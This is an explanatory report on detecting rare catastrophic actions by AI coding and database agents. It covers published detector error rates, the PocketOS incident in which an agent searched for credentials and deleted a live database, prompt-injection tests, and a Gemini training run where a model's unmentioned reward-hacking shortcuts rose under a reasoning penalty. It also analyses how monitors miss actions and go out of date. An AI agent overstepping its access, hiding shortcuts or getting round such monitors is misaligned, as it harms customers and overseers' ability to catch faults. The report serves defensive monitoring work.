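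*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares several solutions on small models with one, two or four layers. The true probabilities range from one in 100,000 to one in a billion.

*Importance sampling* favors inputs that are more likely to produce the token, then reweights the results to correct for that bias. For the rarest tokens, it often finds no input that produces the token and estimates the probability as zero.

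A second approach splits each input's activations into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. A thousand inputs give a million combinations, some of which may produce the token even if none of the original inputs did. But the method treats the two parts as independent, which they usually aren't, and its estimates for rare tokens tend to be too high.

Parulekar and Liu's own method divides one very rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with many sets of activations, keeps those that come closest to producing the token, makes copies of them with small random changes, and repeats. If one in ten sets passes each stage and there are nine stages, the estimated probability is one in a billion. The changes follow a simplified model of which activations are realistic, and the estimates are less accurate when that model is wrong.

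The best method depends on how harmful each kind of error is. One standard measure of error, the Itakura–Saito loss, equals q/p − log(q/p) − 1 for a true probability q and an estimate p. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and an estimate of zero has an infinite loss. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method did best on two of the three models and nearly tied on the other. When they penalised underestimates heavily, the recombination method could do better, because it mostly overestimated. A company worried about irrecoverable deletions would probably prefer it.

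None of these methods can yet estimate the database company's base rate. They estimate the chance of a single token in models far smaller than those that run agents, while a deletion takes many tokens and depends on what the agent's tools return.

### Error rates of detectors in use

AI companies have published error rates for several detectors they run on real traffic or built to run on it. Most of these look for harmful requests or risky actions that the developers could describe in advance, which should be easier than looking for anything unusual.

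Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes separate language models that check requests and answers, mainly for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The developers tried many combinations of thresholds and chose the one that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives under fixed limits, which ranged from 0.5% to 5% for different sets of harmless requests. Out of 5,000 real conversations, the system refused about 19 more (0.38%) than an unprotected model did. In Anthropic's automated tests, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%, so the system stopped about 95% of those that would otherwise have worked.

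A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported a system that flagged only 0.05% of real traffic over a month. A probe that needs little compute checks every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate language model, whose score the system combines with the probe's. In about 198,000 attempts, paid testers found one attack that worked on most of the test questions. The result is impressive, but it doesn't show what share of all harmful requests would get through.

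Two other systems check an agent's actions, as the database company wants to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language model that reviews risky actions before they run. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It checks only actions that would go beyond Codex's usual restricted environment, about 7% of the total.

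| Detector | Flagged in ordinary use | Missed in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini probe (Kramár and colleagues) | 0.7% of short prompts, 1.2% of long ones | 9% of short attacks, 26% of those spread over several messages |
| Claude Code auto mode (Anthropic) | 0.4% of actions | 17% of 52 real cases, 5.7% of 1,000 artificial ones |
| Codex Auto-review (Trębacz and colleagues) | 0.9% of reviewed actions, 0.07% of all actions | 10% of artificial cases in which the agent went too far |

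If the database agent's detector had these false-alarm rates per episode, even the lowest, the 0.05% from Cunningham and colleagues, would mean 500 false alarms a day, fifty times the target. Auto mode's 0.4% would mean 4,000. But auto mode's rate is per action, so an episode with 100 actions would have about a 33% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors were independent.

Some of the flagged cases may not be false alarms, because Trębacz and colleagues measured the 0.9% on actions that users had approved, and users approve nearly everything. The base rates are also much higher than one in a million, both for people asking chatbots for dangerous information and for agents exceeding their instructions.

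In auto mode, lowering the false-positive rate more than doubles the miss rate. The first stage gives a quick yes or no, flagging 8.5% of normal actions and missing 6.6% of the real dangerous ones. A second stage examines the flagged actions more carefully, which reduces false positives to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. Anthropic reports that in most of the misses it examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it.

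The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate for actions like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. The larger test sets are mostly artificial because real examples are hard to find. Trębacz and colleagues also used artificial cases, because OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few dangerous actions. Their reviewer caught 99.3% of cases in which the agent was given hidden instructions to run hostile code or leak data. It caught 90.2% when they included attempts to delete or tamper with data, although they considered most of the additional misses too minor to block.

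In a more recent Anthropic experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 that auto mode let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%. In a separate test with artificial attacks, improvements reduced auto mode's miss rate from 12% to 7%, but Anthropic warns against treating this as the miss rate on real traffic. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

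A detection figure is hard to interpret without a false-positive rate. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its safeguards against cyberattacks for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models, and acknowledged that the new safeguards could get in the way of harmless users. Either a better detector or a lower threshold on the old one could produce that increase.

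None of the smaller tests could have confirmed a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. By the rule of three, 10,000 normal actions without a false alarm show only that the rate is below 0.03%, and the company would need about 300,000 to confirm its target. It can get these with little human review by running the detector silently on real traffic for a day, as Cunningham and colleagues did for a month, and having people check only the episodes it flags. Misses are much harder to find this way because they are among the episodes that raised no alarm. Even if the detector missed 10% of catastrophes, people would have to check about ten million of those episodes for each miss they found.

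## Stopping an action before it takes effect

How long someone has to prevent or reverse a deletion depends on where the check sits in the chain of events. The PocketOS accident is a good example to follow step by step because the cloud provider Railway has published its own account.

### One call, nine seconds

PocketOS's coding agent ran into a mismatch in its login credentials. According to Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume that it assumed belonged only to the test environment. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's side:

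1. The agent found an access token in a file on the user's computer. The token had the broadest scope Railway offers, which covers everything in the account.
2. The agent used the token to send Railway a single request to delete the volume with a certain ID.
3. Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately, as it would have for any routine script.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the nine-second deletion required no confirmation, according to Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026). Someone who clicked "delete" on Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it. Railway has since added the same delay to requests sent by programs.

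### Where a check could have come first

| Check on | Time available | What has already happened |
|---|---|---|
| The request | As long as the company likes | Nothing |
| The plan | As long as the company likes | Nothing |
| Each command | As long as the system holds the command back | Earlier commands in the episode |
| The deletion, inside the tool | 48 hours at Railway today | The data are offline but recoverable |
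| The result | None for this action | Everything, so only a separate copy can help |

A check on the request would have found little evidence of danger, because the request was ordinary in both accounts of the incident. Business Today reports that the agent misread an instruction to clean up unused resources. The agent's own explanation, written afterwards and therefore weak evidence, was that nobody had asked it to delete anything, but Abdelwahab also writes that nobody told the agent to delete a database.

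Limiting the agent's access before the work starts is more useful. Railway already offered tokens restricted to one environment of one project. Such a token would probably have stopped the deletion, unless the test and live systems really did share the volume.

Some agents also present a plan for approval before they begin. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to run a single command. People seem to read plans more carefully, although they may reject many for being clumsy rather than dangerous. But an agent writes its plan before it meets any obstacles. The PocketOS deletion was an improvised response to a login problem, so it probably would not have appeared in a plan.

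Checking each command before it runs can catch improvisation. The agent has to wait for the command's result anyway, so the system can hold the command until the check finishes. The nine seconds matter only if the check runs during the deletion. Checks do slow the agent down. At two seconds each, they add over three minutes to an episode with 100 commands. Anthropic therefore exempts some actions from auto mode, Claude Code's automatic review. The exemptions cover tools that can't change anything and edits inside the project folder, which users can review and reverse. A language model checks the rest.

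At PocketOS, a check on commands would have had two chances to stop the agent, first when it searched for other credentials after a login error and again when it sent the deletion request. Anthropic lists that kind of search among the actions it wants auto mode to block. But the deletion request identified the volume only by an ID beginning 3d2c42fb and did not indicate that the volume held live data. Anyone who approved it without looking up the ID would have been guessing, as the agent was.

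Anthropic has since given auto mode more information about what a command would affect. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, the reviewing model is given the names of the files with unsaved changes. Extra context of this kind was the main reason auto mode's miss rate on artificial attacks fell.

What to look up matters too. In the accident with the swapped labels, looking up the database's name would have reinforced the mistake, while counting the queries customers had sent to that database in the past hour would have revealed it.

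The tool that carries out the command can have its own check. Prisma, which makes database software, reports in *Stop your AI agent dropping your database* that its tool blocks the most destructive commands from agents it detects until a person consents. Railway's delay doesn't require anyone to recognize the danger in advance, but the customer still has to notice the loss within 48 hours, instead of nine seconds. That is likely for a live database but much less likely for an archive that nobody opens for months. A delay also can't bring back a message that someone has already read.

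A check that runs after an action has taken effect can only help repair the damage and prevent the next accident. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes an AI investigator that responds to security alerts about Codex by reading the original request, the commands, the approvals and the results, and then reports to the security team. It has more evidence than any earlier check because it can see what happened. Jacobs reports that PocketOS staff spent hours reconstructing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails before Railway recovered the data.

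### When every step looks ordinary

Checking commands one at a time fails when the harm comes from their combination. Suppose the database agent does three things for a customer:

1. It reduces the number of backups that the system keeps from thirty to one, to save money.
2. It empties a table so that it can reload it.
3. It makes a new backup.

The third command, the backup, destroys the data because the system keeps only one backup, and the new one, with an empty table, replaces the last good one. Making a backup is about the safest thing a database agent can do, so hardly any detector that looked at single commands would block it. If the agent had made the backup first, the same three commands would have been harmless.

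Suppose one episode in 100 changes the number of backups, one in 50 empties a table and one in 20 makes a backup. None of these actions is rare enough on its own to justify an alarm. If they were independent, all three would occur together in about one episode in 100,000, and in the harmful order in about one in 600,000. That is fewer than two episodes a day, so a detector that scored the whole sequence could flag it without raising too many alarms.

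But the detector has to do this before the third command runs, when the episode is still unfinished. *ToolSafe* (2026) expresses the task as

y_t = f(a_t, H_t, u, T),

where a_t is the action the agent proposes at step t, H_t is the history of earlier actions and their results, u is the user's request and T describes the available tools. The output y_t is a verdict on whether the action is safe to run. A detector that scores single commands leaves out H_t and u.

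Rarity is a poor warning sign in long command histories. With 50 common commands, there are about 10¹⁷ possible sequences of ten, so nearly every long episode is the first of its kind. The detector must instead identify which earlier commands change the meaning of the current one. *AgentTrust* (2026) criticizes keyword rules because they can't evaluate several steps together, and general content filters because they assess a command to erase a disk by the surrounding text rather than by whether it can be reversed.

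Developers also have to decide how much history to give the checker. The checker in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) receives the original request and up to 20 earlier steps. If the database agent reduced the number of backups 50 steps ago, the checker's input would not include that step.

But adding more history can make the verdict worse. When Anthropic showed auto mode's reviewing model everything, including the agent's own comments and the results of its commands, the model did worse on real cases in which the agent had gone too far. Anthropic suspects that a longer record is harder to read and that the agent's account of its actions influences the verdict. Showing only the commands gave the fewest misses, but the model then blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic settled on showing the user's messages and the commands. Without the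 command results, the model can't tell whether the agent looked up an ID or invented it.

The history can also be lost when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent receives its instructions as if they came from a user, so a check on that agent alone would find everything authorized. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while the user's original request is still available. Auto mode also reviews everything the second agent did once it finishes, but by then it can only warn the first agent.

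### How well the checks work

These checks can have much higher miss rates on ambiguous tasks than their developers report. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a stress test that placed items the agent was allowed to change beside similar items it wasn't. Of 253 actions, 142 went beyond what the user had authorized. Auto mode stopped 27 of them, a miss rate of 81%, compared with the 17% Anthropic measured on real cases. It also blocked 22 of the 111 permitted actions.

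The problem was partly that many actions were exempt from review. The published rates imply that the reviewing model checked only 91 of the 142 unauthorized actions and missed 64 of those. The other 51 went through without review, so a better model would not have caught them. The experimenters designed the tasks to be confusing, so the 81% miss rate is not a forecast for ordinary use, just as the 17% is not a forecast for hard cases. But ordinary use can be confusing too. At PocketOS, a target that looked like a test volume but held live data misled the agent.

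Evidence from real use is more encouraging. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

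The effect of a check can be hard to separate from that of the agent it protects. Anthropic commissioned a test of *prompt injection*, in which a web page or file contains instructions meant to hijack the agent. None of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so there were almost no successful attacks for it to prevent. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% of attacks succeeded when the agent had full access and 5.8% when Codex's automatic reviewer was on. The setup with the reviewer also restricts what the agent can do without review, which may explain some of the improvement.

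### What to do when the alarm sounds

The simplest response is to block the action and end the episode. The checker that sees 20 earlier steps works this way. It also *fails closed*, meaning it blocks the action if the check breaks down or takes too long. This is safe if stopping is safe, but a false alarm makes the customer lose the whole job. At auto mode's false-positive rate, about a third of episodes with 100 reviewed actions would end early because of a false alarm, some of them halfway through a change to a customer's data.

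Auto mode instead blocks the action, gives the agent the reason, and lets it look for a safer way. After a false alarm, the agent usually has to retry only once. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) describes a similar system in which the agent must abandon or revise the action, and the checker examines any revision.

Retries also give a harmful action more chances to get through. If a check misses 17% of dangerous actions and its errors are independent, an agent that proposes three dangerous versions in a row has a 43% chance of getting at least one past it. Real errors are probably not independent, and an agent that is told why it was blocked will often choose something safer. Still, Anthropic's auto mode stops the agent and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, it ends the program.

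An agent that asks a person for approval at two in the morning may wait until nine for an answer, even if the review takes only a few minutes. People who receive too many questions also stop reading them. With OpenAI's reviewer for Codex, the agent stops for human approval about 200 times less often than it does under manual approval. That leaves people more time for each remaining question, but they still need the right information. A person at PocketOS would have needed to know what the volume contained, not just its ID.

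The agent can also continue with fewer permissions. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a read-only mode for Codex that lets the agent discuss and plan but not make changes. For the database company, switching a suspicious episode to read-only would let the agent finish its analysis while a person reviewed the proposed deletion. If the alarm was false, the customer would get the analysis on time and the deletion a little later. This works less well if the agent is halfway through moving records, because finishing the move and undoing it both require write permission.

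### Halting the system

If one episode suggests that the agent itself is faulty, the company may want to stop more than that episode. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every job has an ID, and the software that runs the models checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. The software stores the answers briefly to cope with the number of requests, which causes the delay. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

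Thirty-five seconds is nearly four times as long as the PocketOS deletion took. At the database company's rate, about 400 episodes would start in that time. Stopping the model's output also doesn't cancel a command it has already sent. A halt is more useful when many commands each do part of the damage. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an alleged accident with Claude Code. If the files were deleted at a steady rate, a halt 35 seconds after the start would have saved about two thirds of them, provided it also stopped any deletion command already running.

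Deciding to halt an action usually takes much longer than halting it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes after monitoring finds something worrying in training or testing. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show it is a false alarm, and should pause the activity if they can't. These two periods can add up to an hour, during which about 42,000 episodes take place at the database company. OpenAI's monitoring also uses roughly 20% as much computing power as generating the output it monitors.

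A false alarm that halts the whole agent stops work for every customer, instead of delaying a single job. Failing closed carries a similar risk. OpenAI's research models stop producing output whenever Control Room is down.

In his ARC essay on mechanistic anomaly detection, Christiano suggests shutting a system down after an alarm and retraining it on the flagged case, but warns that even a temporary shutdown could sometimes cause a catastrophe. Suppose the database agent keeps a hospital's records available by moving them off failing disks, and halting it could cause a disaster as bad as the one the detector is meant to catch. The company should then halt the agent only if the chance that the alarm is real is higher than the chance that halting causes a disaster. With a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, about 8% of alarms are real, so a halt with a 10% chance of disaster would do more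 harm than good. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, even a halt with a 0.1% chance of disaster would do more harm than good. The company could make halting safer by preparing simpler software to take over when the agent stops.

Christiano also warns that there may be no adequate way to supervise the flagged case. The theory of asking for help assumes a mentor who always has an answer, but a real reviewer may not have one. If the agent proposes to reorganize a database by a method that none of the company's engineers understand, they can't tell whether to release the action, and they don't know what to train the agent to do instead. Christiano says only that such cases need another mechanism. The company could let the agent try the method on a copy of the database and inspect the result, which would be easier than judging the method. It couldn't test an email or a payment this way, because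 the outcome depends on what the recipient does.

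## Slow harms, ageing baselines and running both detectors together

Holding a command for review prevents harm only if that command would cause the harm by itself. Some harm builds up over many steps, each too small to matter alone, and a careful reviewer would approve every one of them.

### A thousand small steps

Christiano describes how this could happen in a world with so many safeguards that nobody can quickly make a big change to infrastructure, government or people's own decisions. Every large change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. The stakes in that world are low by his definition, but the situation can still get steadily worse if people can't understand what the AI systems are doing.

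The database agent could do this to a single customer. Suppose every week it replaces 0.5% of the customer's remaining hand-written code with a faster version of its own. Each replacement passes its tests and lowers the bill. After five years the agent has replaced about 73% of the code, and the customer's engineers no longer understand their system well enough to check the agent's work or manage without the agent.

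Low stakes are reassuring because retraining corrects faults before they do much damage, but it can correct only what somebody measures. If reviewers see nothing wrong with a replacement, training encourages the agent to make more like it. Christiano's √T limit then covers only the measured loss, while the unmeasured loss grows in proportion to the number of episodes. At ten cents per episode, the unmeasured loss would be 36.5 million dollars a year, about as much as the loss from 36 irrecoverable deletions.

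Users may not complain about this kind of harm either. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for any that might leave users with false beliefs or lead them to hand moral judgments and personal decisions to the AI. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk, so training on those ratings could make the problem worse.

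Sharma and colleagues argue that single instances may seem harmless but compound over time. In conversations on which users had left feedback, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is uncertain, and different kinds of users may have been leaving feedback by the end of that period. Privacy rules limited the analysis to single transcripts, so it could measure how common conversations with these risks were but could not follow one person over months.

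### Reading many episodes together

Finding harm that builds up requires looking at many episodes together. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic does this for AI agents that operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website might come from someone testing the site, or from a click farm that defrauds advertisers with thousands of fake clicks. A classifier that scores each request separately can't distinguish the two.

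The method has two stages. A language model first reduces each interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, to a summary of a few hundred tokens that records what the user wanted and what happened in the real world. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report rates the possible harm and cites representative interactions so a person can check the originals.

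Staff compared the summaries with the original interactions and judged 96% of them accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether there was harm. Apart from misuse by known testers, the worst they found was limited advertising spam on online marketplaces. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, though its instructions didn't list this as something to look for. Anthropic uses such findings to decide where it needs new classifiers for single interactions.

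The result depends on which episodes the company groups together. A report on one customer's episodes over several years might reveal that the agent was replacing all the code, while a report on one day's episodes would not. If the agent did one slightly harmful thing for each of 10,000 customers, no report on a single customer would show a pattern. Anthropic has a separate tool, Clio, that groups similar conversations across many users.

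A summary can also leave out the detail that matters. "Reduced storage costs as requested" accurately describes an episode in which the agent cut the number of backups from thirty to one. Staff who read only that summary may find it complete, because the importance of the backups becomes clear only alongside other episodes.

### A change that made single outputs look better

Comparing rates can expose a change that would reassure anyone reading one output at a time. An example comes from *reward hacking*, in which a model takes a shortcut that passes a task's check without doing the task properly. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that the best model in one set of tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, did this 0.8% of the time. If a tenth of the database agent's episodes offered such a chance, the agent would take 800 shortcuts a day at that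 rate.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more of the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about as frequent as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

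A monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have reported an improvement. One silent shortcut would have revealed little, because the model had taken some shortcuts silently from the start. But a sample of about two dozen shortcuts is enough to distinguish a silent share of 36.4% from one of 11.2%, with 90% power at the 5% level. To collect that sample, someone has to recognise shortcuts from the solutions alone.

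### How a threshold goes out of date

The per-episode detector's threshold of 4.26 gives ten false alarms a day, but only while normal scores keep the same distribution. If the average normal score rises from 0 to 0.5, a normal episode needs to be only 3.76 standard deviations above the new average to set off the alarm. That happens about once in 12,000 episodes, so the reviewers get 83 false alarms a day, about eight times as many as before.

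Scores can also fall. Suppose the detector catches 90% of catastrophes, and then the scores for normal and catastrophic actions both drop by 0.5. It now catches only 78%, so the miss rate has more than doubled. False alarms have also dropped from ten a day to about one, which the reviewers could easily mistake for an improvement.

An update to the agent can cause either change, even if customers notice no difference. For example, a Mahalanobis detector might read 4,096 independent activations. If an update moves the average of each activation by a tenth of its standard deviation, the squared distance of a normal episode rises by about 41 on average, which is nearly half the squared distance's usual standard deviation of about 90.

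*I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) examines this problem for safety classifiers that read a language model's *embeddings*, the lists of numbers the model uses to represent text. Developers train such a classifier on one version of the model and usually assume that the embeddings will change little in the next. According to Leong's summary in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), the paper found that small changes in the embeddings can destroy the classifier's accuracy while its confidence remains high.

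An aggregate test is well suited to detecting this. Detecting a rise of 0.5 in the average score with 90% power at the 5% level takes about 35 episodes, which the database agent produces in three seconds. Leong tried a similar monitor on four safety classifiers and five kinds of shift, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the latest scores with a fixed reference set. The monitor detected 86.8% of the shifts, with an average delay of about 40 inputs when the window held 100 scores. However, most of the new inputs were harmful prompts and the reference inputs were harmless, so the shifts were larger than a company would usually face.

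The monitor also went out of date. When ordinary traffic became more varied, its false-alarm rate rose 5.4-fold unless Leong recalibrated it on representative traffic.

### Recalibrating without accepting the fault as normal

To recalibrate, the company scores a fresh set of normal episodes and moves the threshold to the level that one in 100,000 of them exceeds. One day's million episodes give a rough estimate of that level. If the company sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score, it can be 95% confident of averaging no more than about 16 false alarms a day. Ten days of episodes would give a tighter limit, but if scores are drifting quickly, the oldest episodes will be out of date.

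Recalibration restores the false-positive rate but may increase the miss rate. If normal scores have risen by 0.5 and the company raises the threshold to match, but catastrophic scores have not changed, the detector catches 78% of catastrophes instead of 90%. To check whether the miss rate has increased, the company has to rerun its staged catastrophes on the current version of the agent. About 35 reruns are enough to detect a fall of 0.5 in their average score 90% of the time.

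A company that can't wait for new episodes could reweight the old ones. If reports made up 10% of the reference set and now make up 30% of the traffic, each old report counts three times. For more complicated changes, Leong trained a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and used its output to set the weights. This failed without warning for three of the four safety classifiers. The embeddings contained so many numbers that the classifier could separate old from new perfectly, so every old input got the lowest permitted weight, which is the same as not reweighting. Reducing the embeddings to 32 numbers first helped with one kind of shift, but Leong didn't check whether it helped with the others.

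The greater danger is that the new reference set contains the fault. Suppose the fault appears in one episode in 50,000, or 20 a day, and these episodes score 6 on average. The old threshold of 4.26 catches about 96% of them. If the company then recalibrates on that day's episodes without removing the bad ones, the new threshold is the day's tenth-highest score, which is close to 6. The next day, the detector catches only about half of the bad episodes.

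Removing every flagged episode, however, would increase the number of false alarms each day. Suppose there is no fault, and ten normal episodes set off the alarm. If the company removes them and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest remaining score, the new threshold is the twentieth-highest score overall, and about 20 normal episodes will set off the alarm the next day. Repeating the procedure would raise that to about 30 the day after. The company should therefore remove only the episodes that reviewers have confirmed as harmful and keep the false alarms in the set.

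A fault can also enter the reference set too slowly for anyone to notice. Suppose the average score rises by 0.001 a day and the company compares each day with the one before. Chance alone moves the difference between two days by about 0.0014, so the daily test usually detects nothing, even as the average rises by 0.37 over a year. Against a fixed reference set of thirty million episodes, the same drift would be detectable within a week. Leong keeps the reference set fixed for this reason.

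But a fixed set eventually differs from current traffic for many harmless reasons. The company therefore needs a recent set for the alarm threshold and a fixed one for the aggregate test. It should replace the fixed set only after people have explained how the new episodes differ and decided that the difference is acceptable.

### One day with both detectors

Suppose the company installs a new version of the agent at nine in the morning. The day could run like this:

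1. Before nine, staff run the new version on copies of ordinary jobs and on the staged deletions. They use the ordinary jobs to set the threshold. If the staged deletions score lower than they did with the old version, staff postpone the installation or require a person to approve every deletion.
2. From nine, the per-episode detector receives the customer's request, the earlier commands, the proposed command and facts about its target, such as the age of the newest backup and the number of recent queries. If the score is above the threshold, the system holds the command and makes the episode read-only until a person has reviewed it.
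3. The aggregate detector receives the score of every episode, including the ones that the company blocked. It also receives numbers that don't depend on the score, such as the share of deletions for which the agent first checked the backup. A sequential test compares all of these with the fixed reference set.
4. An alarm from the aggregate detector calls in an investigator. The company delays all deletions until the investigator has finished.
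5. In the evening, a language model summarises each customer's episodes together with summaries from earlier months. Staff read the reports it grades as most worrying and a random sample of the rest.
6. Staff then remove confirmed harmful episodes from both reference sets. They recalibrate only if they have found a harmless explanation for any shift.

Blocked episodes have to stay in the aggregate detector's data. If the new version attempts many more deletions and the per-episode detector stops most of them, the attempts are the best evidence that something is wrong.

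Each detector reduces the losses that the other would allow. Suppose the new version raises the average score by 0.1 and attempts an irrecoverable deletion in one episode in 10,000, or 100 a day. With only a per-episode detector that catches 90% of these attempts, the company still loses ten databases a day. The aggregate detector alerts after about two minutes. If people then take an hour to confirm the fault and restore the old version, the agent attempts about four deletions in that time. All four would succeed with the aggregate detector alone, but with both detectors the company loses 0.4 databases on average.

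### Feeding a catch to the other detector

Staff can use a deletion that the per-episode detector stops to work out what the aggregate detector should count. Suppose a reviewer confirms the catch and finds that the agent skipped its usual check for a backup. Staff then search the reference set and find that the agent skips this check in one episode in 1,000. One in 1,000 of those episodes ends in catastrophe because no backup exists, which accounts for the one catastrophe a day.

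Skipped checks are much easier to monitor than catastrophes. If the rate of catastrophes doubled from one a day to two, the company would need about twelve days to detect the change with 90% power at the 5% level, and the agent would attempt about 24 deletions in that time. Skipped checks happen 1,000 times a day, so the company could detect a doubling in about 17 minutes. This works as long as skipped checks keep causing about the same share of catastrophes.

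Findings from the shift detector should also be used to improve the per-episode detector. If an investigator traces a shift to skipped backup checks, the company can give the per-episode detector a new input recording whether the backup was checked, and hold every deletion where it wasn't. Staff can also stage more deletions with skipped checks to better estimate how many the detector would miss.

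Training the agent itself on the alarms is riskier. An agent that loses reward whenever it sets off the detector may learn to delete databases without setting it off, much as Google's model learned to take shortcuts without mentioning them. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes Google's policy of using what its monitors find to strengthen its defences, but avoiding training models directly against the monitors. thezvi suspects that indirect pressure may still be making the reasoning harder to monitor. The database company could train the agent to check backups, leave the anomaly score out of the reward, and then rerun the staged deletions to see whether the detector still catches them.

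### When neither alarm sounds

Running both detectors helps much less against a catastrophe unconnected to any wider change. If the per-episode detector misses 10% of isolated catastrophes, adding the aggregate detector doesn't reduce that figure, because one episode in a million hardly moves any average.

The two detectors can also share a weakness. If a score is no better than guessing, as the scores for the quirky version of Llama were on some questions, its average may be uninformative too, even over a million episodes. The aggregate detector should therefore also receive data from other sources, such as the age of each backup. But neither detector can use the data that would reveal a fault if nobody has thought to record it.

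Slow harm can get past both detectors and the evening reports. If every customer's code changes at the same slow rate, no customer looks unusual, and people may read an accurate report of the change and approve of it. The fixed reference set would show that the agent now writes more of the code than it did a year ago. Someone would still have to decide whether that was bad, and the customers' engineers would become less able to help.

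The accident with the swapped database labels could get past every check the first time it happens. The detector's score is close to 0 unless its inputs already include the number of recent queries. The day's average doesn't change, and the evening summary records that the agent deleted an old test database at the customer's request. The company finds out when the customer calls. If the company delays deletions for 48 hours, as Railway now does, it can still restore the data.
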